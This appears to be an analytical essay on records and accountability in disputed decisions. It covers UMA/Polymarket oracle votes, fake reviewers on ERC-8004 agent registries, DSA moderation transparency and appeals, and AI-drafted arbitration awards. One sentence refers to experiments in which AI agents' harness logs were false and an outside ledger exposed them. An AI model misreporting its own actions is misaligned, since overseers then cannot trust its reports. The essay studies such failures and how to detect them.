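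"Wrong" here means different from the winning vote. Liu, Yang and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) that where the vote is final, it defines the correct answer, so it can't be checked against anything independent. A voter who reads the news correctly but expects a large holder to vote the other way has a financial reason to follow the large holder.

The record of all this is unusually good because the blockchain holds each proposal, dispute, reset and settlement, along with changes to the rules. From it, Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, a dispute rate of about 1%. Nechepurenko also found 1,549 official clarifications, with 1,711 links between a clarification and a request for an answer. In 83% of those links, the clarification came after the request was made but before anyone had proposed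 an answer. Polymarket was making these requests when it opened a market (UMA, *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers*, 2025), so people could have bet before the rule was clarified. A reviewer can at least see when the wording changed, which the parties in the photo case couldn't do for "truck".

The ledger does not show when the evidence for an answer became public, so nobody can tell from it alone whether a proposal was premature. Nechepurenko could also match only 56% of the questions to Polymarket's catalogue by exact identifier. The votes don't include reasons either. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes the traders arguing over outcomes in an online chatroom.

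### The contested rulings of 2025

In March 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. The price of "Yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement (Malwa, 2025, *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*). Someone had proposed "Yes" early, others challenged it, and the UMA vote settled on "Yes". Anyone who bought at nine cents got back about eleven times their money.

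Users suspected a large token holder of swinging the vote. Polymarket said the bet had resolved too soon and promised clearer rules, but denied that this was a market failure that called for refunds. The $7 million in the headlines was trading volume, which counts a share every time it changes hands, so the winners' payout was probably much smaller.

This outcome did not require anyone to alter a vote, so an intact record could still contain a wrong ruling, as in the photo case.

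In a similar case in January, bettors had complained after losing a $120 million bet that TikTok wouldn't be banned before May, as Craig reported for DL News. Then came a dispute over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, in a market that The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) puts at $237 million. What counts as a suit is the same sort of question as what counts as a truck, but with about a million times as much money involved.

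In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace between the US and Iran was stuck because of disagreement over the meaning of "permanent", according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

### Who holds the votes

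A 2025 survey of prediction markets, also titled *SoK*, found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA votes and thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes* reported a May 2026 Wall Street Journal analysis, which found that nine wallets had cast about half the votes on Polymarket disputes over three years. One person can own several wallets, and one wallet can hold tokens for many people, so these figures may understate or overstate how concentrated control is.

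The Journal also linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that at least one voter had money on the outcome in about one dispute in five. This doesn't show how often such a voter changed the result. But a court would ask a judge to disclose this kind of conflict, and reporters could find it only because the votes and bets are on public ledgers.

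Hart Lambur, UMA's chief executive, defended it by telling DL News that voters have "a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules" for the long-run health of the system. The idea is that a crooked ruling would damage confidence in UMA and so lower the value of the voters' own tokens.

Liu and colleagues find this deterrent too weak because the fall in the token's value has no fixed relation to what a voter could win on one bet, and none of it compensates the people who lost. Their objection seems to me only partly right for small bets, where a large holder would be risking a lot to gain little. The weakness is much more worrying when hundreds of millions of dollars depend on one word.

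### The whitelist and what it left alone

UMA's main rule change restricted who may propose an answer. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a new contract managed by Polymarket, and UMA's voters passed it on 6 August 2025 (The Block, *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*). Disputes still go to the token holders.

The first whitelist had 40 addresses. According to *The Proposer Whitelist*, on the community site Polymarket Guide, these addresses had made 96% of the previous three months' proposals with 99.7% accuracy, against 85.8% for everyone else. These figures imply that other proposers made about two thirds of the mistakes with 4% of the proposals. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that in the first month of enforcement, incorrect proposals fell by 59%, close to what excluding those proposers would predict, and disputes fell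 by 68%. By November the list had grown to 177 addresses.

The whitelist was a sensible fix, since Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges in their data came from proposals made before the specified time. It might have stopped the Ukraine proposal. But as a critic quoted by Polymarket Guide objected, the problem lay in how UMA verifies answers, and the whitelist doesn't change the vote. The number of disputes didn't stay down either. Outlook Money reports that 230 contracts went through the dispute process in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, though the growth of betting may account for some of the increase.

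Liu and colleagues propose a second level of review, in which anyone who thinks a vote was wrong could post a deposit and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could confiscate the tokens behind a wrong vote and use them to compensate people who lost because of it. Each disputed market would need enough tokens at risk to make cheating unprofitable. In a simulation on past Polymarket and UMA data, under middling assumptions about voters' costs, the rewards needed to attract enough voters were at most about $120 for 99% of the markets the scheme accepted. The scheme again requires a trusted party, though only for appeals.

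### Ratings on a public ledger

Rulings also affect ratings. Crapis and colleagues recommend that a completed job count in the seller's favour and that a rejected one count against it or not at all, depending on the reason. They suggest recording this through ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agent registries that went live on 29 January 2026.

ERC-8004 has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it. The Reputation Registry takes feedback from clients. The Validation Registry records the results of independent checks of an agent's work, which range from 0 to 100 in the published draft.

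Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the first two registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found no working deployment of the Validation Registry on any of them. Under the draft, an agent's owner would choose the agent's validator, a weakness that should be fixed before anyone relies on the validation results.

A feedback record stores a number, two free-text tags and a flag that shows whether the feedback was withdrawn. The link to any supporting file and the file's hash go into the blockchain's event log. The reviewer need not supply a file, so the seller's record after the photo dispute might be only a 0 with the tag "quality".

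| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
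| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Reviewers have used the same field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and dollars of revenue. The contract's own summary is a plain average of these numbers, so a single extreme value can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one entry of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

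Limiting scores to 100 would stop that but not the cheaper method in the table's last row. The median agent needs only one more perfect score to pass 90. Little money depends on most of these scores yet. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments that the researchers could attribute to it, though that is 259 times the cost of the attack.

### Fake reviewers

The contract stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues looked for such wallets by tracing who first put money into each reviewer's wallet, and flagged groups with a common source. A shared source suggests common control but doesn't prove it, because a platform may fund wallets for unrelated users. Other suspicious patterns included groups of reviewers that moved through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and tags, and a reviewer on Base that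 rated a single agent 1,181 times.

Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required the agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it. This would have kept strangers from rating the agent, but an agent can sign permissions for its own fake clients, and according to the draft the requirement only partly prevents spam. The deployed version dropped it. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, capping each reviewer's influence, and requiring proof of a payment or task for every review. Proof of payment makes reviews somewhat harder to fake, but an owner could pay its own agent from a second wallet and get nearly all the money back. Xiong and colleagues also suggest treating wallets with a common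 source of funds as one reviewer, which would make such payments less useful.

### Replies, corrections and fresh starts

If the photo seller later persuades an arbitrator that the refund was wrong, the 0 stays on its record. Anyone may reply to a review, so the seller can post a link to the arbitrator's decision with its hash, but a reply doesn't change the average. Only the reviewer can withdraw the rating, and the ledger still keeps it, marked as withdrawn. If the reviewer is a judge's contract that nobody programmed to withdraw ratings, no one can correct the mistake. It would be better for the job's terms to require whoever posts a rating to withdraw it if the ruling behind it is overturned.

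The seller can more easily escape a bad record by registering again. Anyone can register for a small fee, and the new number has no history. An owner can also sell an agent's number along with its feedback, so the new owner takes over a good or bad record that someone else built. Buyers can't treat every transfer as suspicious. One platform's account on Base transferred 6,909 of the 6,975 identities it had received to separate addresses, apparently as part of its normal service.

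If buyers distrusted every agent without a history, they would also hurt honest newcomers. A deposit that an agent forfeits after losing a dispute would make abandoning a bad name more expensive, if sellers have reason to trust the dispute process. *AgentValve* (2026) instead has each agent limit how much it will risk on the agents it knows. A dishonest agent can create a thousand identities that vouch for one another, but they can't raise the total that honest agents have agreed to risk on the group. In the photo case, a buyer with a $50 limit for unknown sellers would have ordered 250 labels first.

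## Content moderation: reasons, appeals and outside review

Facebook removed a nude photo by a photographer from Czechia, although both nipples were blurred, as the rules of its owner, Meta, require. In December 2025 the photographer took the case to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions. The body disagreed with the removal and recommended restoring the photo for adults only. Meta restored the photo in March 2026. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 describes the case.

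In the labelling case, the buyer and the seller had agreed on the terms and the judge. Here Meta wrote the rule on nudity, decided the photo broke it, and kept the record of that decision. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), fully in force since February 2024, requires something in writing at each stage of such a dispute.

| Stage | What exists in writing | Who writes it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
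| Removal (Article 17) | A statement of reasons | The platform | The photographer |
| Publication (Article 24) | An entry in a public database, without the photo or personal data | The platform. The European Commission adds a number and a time | Anyone |
| Internal appeal (Article 20) | A complaint and a reasoned reply | The photographer and the platform | Both of them. The public sees totals |
| Outside review (Article 21) | A case file and a ruling | The outside body, using content it requests from the platform | The parties. The public sees totals and some case summaries |

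### The statement of reasons

Facebook owed the photographer a statement of reasons by the time the removal took effect. In the Council of the European Union's text of the Act, the statement has to give the type of restriction, the facts behind it, whether a complaint or the platform's own checks led to it, and any use of software to find the content or decide about it. A platform that relies on its own terms has to name the clause and explain how the content broke it. Every statement also has to explain how to appeal.

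The Act requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) notes that the Act gives no benchmark for judging this. The list of required contents also omits much of what a reviewer would need to work through the decision again. Facebook does not have to include the photo as reviewed by its staff or software, the version of any model that flagged it, or that model's score. It does not have to sign the statement either, so a photographer may have only a saved message or a screenshot to prove what the statement said.

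According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the Commission keeps its own record of more than 790 sets of terms from more than 400 services and checks them for changes several times a day. A reviewer could use this collection to look up Meta's published nudity rule as it stood on the day of the removal, but not any internal instructions that Meta's moderators or models followed.

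### The public database

Platforms also have to remove personal data from each statement and send it to the *DSA Transparency Database*, which the European Commission has run since September 2023. In early September 2026 the database held 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day, from 367 platforms. The platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

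Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, a site that reprocesses the Commission's data, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the volume. The second and third most common violations on the Commission's list are unsafe products and faulty consumer information. The share of disputes like the photographer's that software alone decided may therefore differ from 43%.

The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out what an entry contains. For the Czech photo, Facebook would fill in the restriction, the dates of the post and the decision, the clause of its terms, an explanation of up to 2,000 characters, and a category. It would also state whether software detected the photo and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. The Commission's server adds an identifier and the time of arrival. There is no field for the photo, a hash of it, or the outcome of an appeal. The Commission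 checks the entries for consistency, but it doesn't have the photo to compare with Facebook's explanation, so every entry is the platform's own account.

The category may reveal very little. Since July 2025 the database has had no category for nudity. "Nudity" is now an optional keyword, which Ranucci and colleagues found under the catch-all category "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". If Facebook left the keyword blank, someone filtering by category would learn only that the photo broke some other rule. Snapchat put 93% of its entries in this category in the second half of 2025 (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*).

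Ranucci and colleagues think the form itself encourages this. Anything a platform's terms prohibit is also a violation of those terms, so a platform often has two correct answers and no rule for choosing between them. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to sort passages from the terms of 31 services into the categories, but it agreed poorly with the one person who labelled 75 passages as a check. The overlaps between categories are better evidence because anyone can see them in the published form.

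*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) found that the explanations in the free-text fields were often formulaic and machine-generated, which limits how well they can make up for vague categories. It also estimated that more than 99.8% of statements relied on the platform's own terms rather than on a law.

The photographer is the outsider best placed to spot a false entry, but would struggle to find it. Facebook submitted about a million statements a day in the second half of 2025. Article 17 does not oblige Facebook to tell the photographer the entry's identifier, and the Commission's tool for looking up a platform's identifier works only with a platform's access token.

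Entries also become harder to find over time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they leave the search tool after 180 days, and the downloadable daily files move to the Commission's internal storage after 540 days. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform, so by the time an outside body rules on a late complaint, the entry may no longer be searchable.

Each daily file comes with a hash that lets users detect a damaged download but not a change by the Commission, because the Commission computes the hash. The Commission warns that its own quality checks may affect the database's content, and it posts announcements about them. The hash function, SHA-1, is also a poor choice, because researchers have since 2017 been able to produce two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. If the Commission published a daily Merkle root somewhere outside its control, a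 researcher could prove which version of the data a study had used.

### Two accounts from the same company

Very large platforms also publish totals of their moderation decisions every six months. The first reports in a common format came out in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues compared them with all 630 million statements that eight social media platforms sent to the database for the same months. The two sources should roughly agree on how often a platform acted on its own initiative to enforce its terms.

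| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Some gaps run the other way. Snapchat's entries attribute 1.76 million actions to notices about illegal content, but its report counts 2,961.

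The platforms' labels for automation are no more consistent. Facebook and Instagram describe heavy use of fully automated moderation in their reports, yet they marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, although it made practically all of them on the day the content appeared. Two of the same researchers had already found similar contradictions at these three platforms during the database's first 100 days, in *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023). *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), which examined 439 million statements, also found inconsistent reporting. The 43% on the Commission's home page is calculated from labels that companies apply in different ways.

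The Act requires platforms to submit statements without undue delay. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 31 days. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days and had a median delay of about 18 days. The other six usually reported within a day or so, although Pinterest once stopped reporting for 16 days.

Comparing two accounts exposed these problems, much as an outside ledger exposed false harness logs in the experiments by Dai and colleagues, but here a single company wrote both accounts. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which figure is right, or detect a decision that a platform left out of both. Different counting rules may explain some of the gaps. Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, and the auditors are better placed to investigate because platforms must give them access to all relevant data, including internal systems.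 The platforms pay for these audits, but the fee is not allowed to depend on the result.

### The internal appeal

The photographer could complain to Facebook electronically and free of charge. Article 20 requires the platform to reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and to send a reasoned reply either way. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and software may not make them alone.

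Users contested 165 million decisions in this way over two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Readers of the database can't tell which ones, because its entries have no field for the result of an appeal.

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not let users explain their case or attach evidence. Without that option, the photographer couldn't point out the blur, and the record of the appeal would contain only Meta's reasoning. Meta disagreed and said it had already changed its appeals process to comply with the Act. A preliminary finding does not establish a breach, but platforms risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's note *Commission presses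 platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

### Outside review and default decisions

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. Appeals Centre Europe handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, and users pay nothing. It checks whether the platform's decision followed the platform's own policies, including any exceptions that take account of human rights.

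To review a decision, the outside reviewer asks the platform for the removed post, or for the last post that led to a suspension. For a reported post that the platform left online, it can open the link the user supplied instead. If the platform does not send the requested content within 30 days, the reviewer may make a default decision, which is a ruling for the user on procedural grounds alone.

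Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions: 7,378 by default, 1,714 overturning the platform after a review of the content, and 1,193 upholding it. The share of defaults varied widely by type of dispute.

| Type of dispute | Decisions | Default decisions | Decisions after review | Overturned after review |
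|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform left a reported post up | More than 3,200 | About 1,100 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed a post | Nearly 1,800 | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended an account | About 5,000 | Nearly all | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 5,000 in the last row is an estimate from the other totals. The centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, so it reviewed fewer than 3% of them. The pattern probably reflects who besides the platform has access to the evidence. Anyone can open a post that is still online, but the platform may have the only copy of a removed one, and a suspended user may not know which post caused the suspension.

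These disputes would be undecidable under Zhao's method. A default decision resolves the uncertainty against the platform, which had the evidence and did not produce it. This is sensible, but the user still doesn't learn whether the post broke the platform's rules.

### Why 59% is not an error rate

Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it reviewed (1,714 of 2,907). This rate covers only reviewed cases, so it is not an estimate of platforms' overall error rate.

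People mostly contest decisions they think are wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and makes a mistake on 1% of them. If users contest 1 in 100 of the wrongful removals and 1 in 10,000 of the rightful ones, the outside body will see 100 wrongful removals and 99 rightful ones. It will overturn about half, although the platform was right 99% of the time. Facebook's own figures imply that about 4% of its automated actions are mistakes. Nobody outside Meta can check that figure, but a 52% overturn rate on contested removals is compatible with it.

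The overall overturn rate also depends on the mix of cases. Almost half of the reviews concerned alleged hate speech that platforms had left up, and the overturn rate for these was 70%. Three civil society groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes. They had searched for hate speech that platforms had missed, and they won 68% of the time. Without their cases, the overall rate would be about 54%.

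Platforms also influenced the sample, because they mostly decided which cases the centre could review. The share of wrong decisions among the 10,285 would be 17% if the platforms had been right in every default case and 88% if they had been wrong in every one. The data aren't enough to narrow this range. A platform could also lower the published rate by sending only the cases it expected to win.

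The reviewers can also make mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe publishes summaries of a few cases but not the posts or the full files, so outsiders can't check its judgment either. It promises to give the parties more information about its reasons.

The Commission's 30% figure for internal appeals has the same limits, and the platforms decided those appeals themselves. In the same announcement, the Commission reported that out-of-court bodies had reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned 52%, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). Pingen's summary implies that this count covers two years, but it probably covers a shorter period, because Appeals Centre Europe alone reviewed nearly 3,000 cases in the year to March 2026.

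### Why the content does not arrive

Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The platforms' explanations come second-hand, from bodies that complain about the platforms. According to Appeals Centre Europe, platforms sometimes say they can't find the content, even though the user has supplied every detail the platforms had agreed was necessary, or they send something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. Some platforms argue that a ban for repeatedly sharing possibly violating content falls outside Article 21, which the centre disputes. YouTube says the DSA doesn't cover comments.

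Eder, Russo and colleagues write in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms have trouble tracing a decision through their own systems, and so can't easily find the post or the account's history. Several of these researchers work for Tremau, which sells software for tracing decisions, and the others work for User Rights, an outside body in Berlin that often has to wait for the data. RTR, the Austrian body, blamed a platform's complicated sign-up process for poor cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases.

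Suspensions may also have a simpler explanation. Most of the suspended users who came to Appeals Centre Europe had been suspended under the platforms' account rules, not for a particular type of post. A platform that bans an account because it looks fake may have no offending post to send. It would still have the signals that led to the ban, and nobody outside the platform can review the decision without them.

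Platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission are negotiating common practices for sharing this material. In the meantime, the centre maintains that platforms must supply the content in every eligible case.

### Rulings that do not bind

Article 21 requires both sides to engage in good faith, but outside bodies can't impose a settlement, so the platform may reject the ruling. The Czech photographer was luckier than the three civil society groups. They won hundreds of rulings, but Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The centre also ruled against TikTok over a video that used AI to fabricate a newsreader's words about the war in Ukraine, but the video was still online in mid-April 2026.

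User Rights asks platforms what they did after each ruling, so its figures are more complete. It received 8,749 cases in 2025 and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. In 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, it found the platform's decision unjustified. This high rate partly reflects platforms' failure to supply information. Eder and colleagues report that in disputes over restricted content where the platform should have supplied the content, 66% of the decisions were based on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the user. In cases with a full legal review, the platform's assessment was rejected 72.1% of the time.

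| Outcome at User Rights, 2025 | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| The platform ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended | Nearly 90% | About 13% |
| The user got what they asked for | 69% | Below 7% |

The first row includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so it doesn't only measure compliance with rulings against the platform. Still, the gap between the companies is too wide to attribute to the procedure, which is the same for both.

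Much of the benefit to users comes from early corrections. The platform sees the complaint at the start and may reverse its decision before User Rights rules. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases. The rate was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another.

A platform that ignores rulings still faces some pressure. Very large platforms must reduce the risks their services create, and Article 35 lists implementing these rulings as one possible measure. Eder and colleagues note that platforms must also publish the share of rulings they implement. The photographer could sue at any stage, and a reasoned ruling that the blur met Meta's policy would be useful in court. A default decision would be much less useful because it contains no finding about the photo.

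### Illegal content

No one claimed that the photo was illegal. If someone had reported it under Article 16 as illegal, they would have had to explain why and give the exact link, and Facebook would have had to tell them what it decided. A statement of reasons for illegal content has to name the law and explain how the content breaks it.

Platforms mostly avoid reporting content as illegal. LinkedIn and Pinterest told the Commission that when content breaks both the law and their own rules, they file it under their own rules. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Snapchat regularly used the optional field for noting that such content was also illegal, in 28.9% of cases. X submits statements only about illegal content, and almost all of its 218,000 entries describe synthetic media. Kaushal and colleagues suggest one likely reason for relying on terms, which is that laws differ between EU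 countries and a platform's terms don't. Because platforms file this way, the database can't show how much illegal content they remove.

The choice also limits the review, because Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about illegal content. It can find that a post broke Meta's hate speech policy but not that it broke the law. Users who want a ruling on the law need a body certified in that area, or a court.

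### What a commitment to the photo would change

When Facebook removed the photo, it could have put a commitment to its stored copy in both the photographer's statement and the public entry. The commitment's secret random value would have kept anyone who already had the photo from matching it to the entry, and the Commission's server would have recorded when the entry arrived. If Facebook had later sent Appeals Centre Europe a copy without the blur, or the photographer had sent one with a blur added after the removal, that copy would not have matched the commitment. The whole dispute was about the blur, and nothing in the present database could reveal either substitution.

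This commitment would not have prevented the 7,378 default decisions, because a platform that doesn't send the photo won't send the random value either. The commitment would prove that the platform had some file when it made the decision. That would make it slightly more embarrassing for the platform to say it can't locate the file, but the file may be gone by then.

The design would achieve more if Facebook also had to give the photographer the random value and its stored copy with the statement. Facebook would have to send its own copy because it compresses pictures on upload, so the photographer's original file would have a different hash. The photographer could pass the random value and the copy to the outside body, which would check them against the public entry and review the photo without Meta's help. About 1,200 of the default decisions concerned removed posts, and many of those might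 have become rulings on the content. The photographer could also object at once if Facebook had committed to the wrong picture, and the evidence would survive if Facebook had to delete its copy.

Platforms could not return everything this way. For example, they can't send child abuse material back to the person who posted it, so only the authorities could open the commitment for some content.

Suspended accounts are harder to handle, and they make up most of the defaults. The platform would have to commit to every post and earlier warning behind the ban and hand them all over. If the ban relies on signals that an account is fake, platforms will object that spammers could use the disclosure to avoid detection. A platform could deposit the evidence with an outside body, which would open it only if the user complained. But that would create another store of personal data, most of it about people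 who never complain.

When a reported post stays online, the platform should include the commitment in its reply to the person who reported it. If the author edits the post before the outside body opens the link, the body will know the post has changed.

Commitments inside entries don't help with decisions that never reach the database. To expose those, the statement sent to the user should include the entry's identifier, and the Commission should let anyone look it up. Few people would check their own, but a consumer group could collect a few hundred statements from volunteers and count how many had no entry. That would give the Commission an independent check on X's or Snapchat's reporting. Trujillo and colleagues suggest hashing the six-monthly report files when platforms submit them. That would reveal later edits, but not the contradictions they found, which were in the files from the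 start.

The outside bodies could also log their rulings, along with the platform's signed receipt for each ruling and any answer it gives. If the platform left a post up, a monitor could open the link a month later and record whether the post is still there. The platform could still refuse to comply, but a regulator assessing its risk measures under Article 35 would have a list of refusals to ask about.

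## AI in arbitration, courts and public agencies

An arbitration award binds both sides, unlike a ruling from Appeals Centre Europe, which a platform can ignore. Courts will normally enforce the award without reviewing whether it is right. Parties accept this partly because they have a say in choosing the arbitrator. If they later suspect that a model wrote the award, they are disputing who made the judgment, and the arbitrator usually holds the best evidence of that.

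### Five authorities that nobody could find

On 22 April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* because the legal authorities behind it did not exist. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI.

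The Centre de Santé Osman provides accommodation and care for adults under contract to a Montreal health authority that is now part of Santé Québec. It claimed about CA$1.2 million for August 2019 to July 2022, when it had places available but received no payment. The agreement governing the contract gave providers 90 days to send written notice of a disagreement. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and ARIHQ, which represents such providers, sent the notice in August 2024. The arbitrator heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and a month later dismissed the claim as too late.

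His reasoning on the 90-day limit relied on five authorities.

| What the award cited | What the court found |
|---|---|
| A 2016 article on time limits by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand | No trace of the article |
| A 2005 Court of Appeal decision about a Montreal workers' union | No such decision. The reference number belongs to another case |
| A 2011 Superior Court decision involving Yellow Pages | The same |
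| A 2002 Court of Appeal decision involving a school board | The same |
| An arbitration award involving the hospital CHU Ste-Justine | No such award. A similar number leads to a labour tribunal ruling about a 30-day limit set by statute, not by contract |

The arbitrator referred to other cases only when summarising the parties' arguments. The law firm Gowling WLG counts the labour tribunal ruling as a sixth authority, although the arbitrator did not refer to it separately.

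Santé Québec argued that the court had to hear from an expert before it could conclude that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan answered that the court only had to find this more likely than not, the ordinary civil standard, and that looking up the references was enough to show they were false.

A Quebec court can annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure, but not because the award is wrong. Sheehan applied a two-step test to decide whether a breach is serious enough to justify annulment. The court first asks whether the breach was significant, which excludes formal slips that could not have affected the outcome. If it was, the court considers, in the context of that arbitration, whether the breach undermined the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award. Here the parties were entitled to a decision made by the person they had chosen and supported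 by his own reasons. The invented authorities were central to the reasons he gave, and a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have made him reconsider.

The second step is more debatable on these facts. The clinic had also argued that the 90-day limit was illegal, but Sheehan rejected this, citing a genuine 2012 Court of Appeal decision that upheld a similar 120-day notice clause. An arbitrator who had checked the references might have found that decision and reached the same result by better reasoning. That could matter under English law, where, as Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* explains, a challenger must show that the tribunal might well have decided differently without the irregularity. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Quebec rule closely follows the New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce each other's awards,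 so courts elsewhere may find the judgment useful.

Sheehan left arbitrators considerable room to use AI. They may still use clerks, research assistants and translators, and may consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons. The court found nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool, and accepted that an award with false references could survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a minor issue.

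### If the citations had been real

The court inferred from the false references that the arbitrator had delegated his authority. But according to Mayer Brown, he told Global Arbitration Review in an interview that he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and did not check them. If so, he had already made his decision when he used the tool.

The text of the award doesn't show which account is right, but a dated draft could. If the arbitrator had sent the hash of his draft to a timestamping service before he opened the tool, a court could have seen which paragraphs existed beforehand. The version history in his word processor would be weaker evidence because he controls it. The tool's provider may also have logged his request and its reply, which would give the court a record kept by someone else. The judgment mentions neither kind of record.

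If all five citations had been real and relevant, nothing in the award would have pointed to AI. The losing side has three months to apply for annulment, and in this case it filed only days before the deadline, even though there were false references to find. Mayer Brown suggests that inconsistent reasoning could be another sign of AI use, but people also write inconsistent awards without AI.

The judgment will therefore mostly affect careless arbitrators. An arbitrator who decides alone but adds a faulty citation is likely to face a challenge, while one who asks a model who should win and then checks every citation is not, even though the latter has given up more of the decision. Checking citations is still useful because it makes the arbitrator read the cases, which may change their mind.

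### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that could be decided on documents alone. The AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page now also lists commercial disputes of the same kind. Both parties have to agree to use the AI arbitrator.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), together with that page, set out the process:

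1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses and the contract calls for AAA arbitration, the case goes to an ordinary arbitration.
2. Each side sends in its arguments, evidence and legal authorities on a fixed schedule.
3. The model summarises these submissions and the key issues. The parties check the summaries and can comment on them.
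4. The software picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster, who must disclose any conflict of interest.
5. The model analyses the key issues, and the arbitrator can edit its work.
6. The model drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, then signs it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

This design deals with the fault in the Quebec case fairly well. The model and the arbitrator may consider only the positions, arguments and evidence the parties submitted, so a citation that neither side supplied would stand out. The parties also know in advance that a model will write the first draft, which makes it harder to object that the arbitrator departed from the procedure. These safeguards may not be enough in every country. French law, for example, allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator,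 and Mayer Brown thinks a French court could annul an award that AI had in effect decided.

The parties check the summary but never see the model's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it after a brief review. The association's web page describes the model as mainly an analytical and summarising tool, but under its rules both parties consent to have it "make a preliminary decision".

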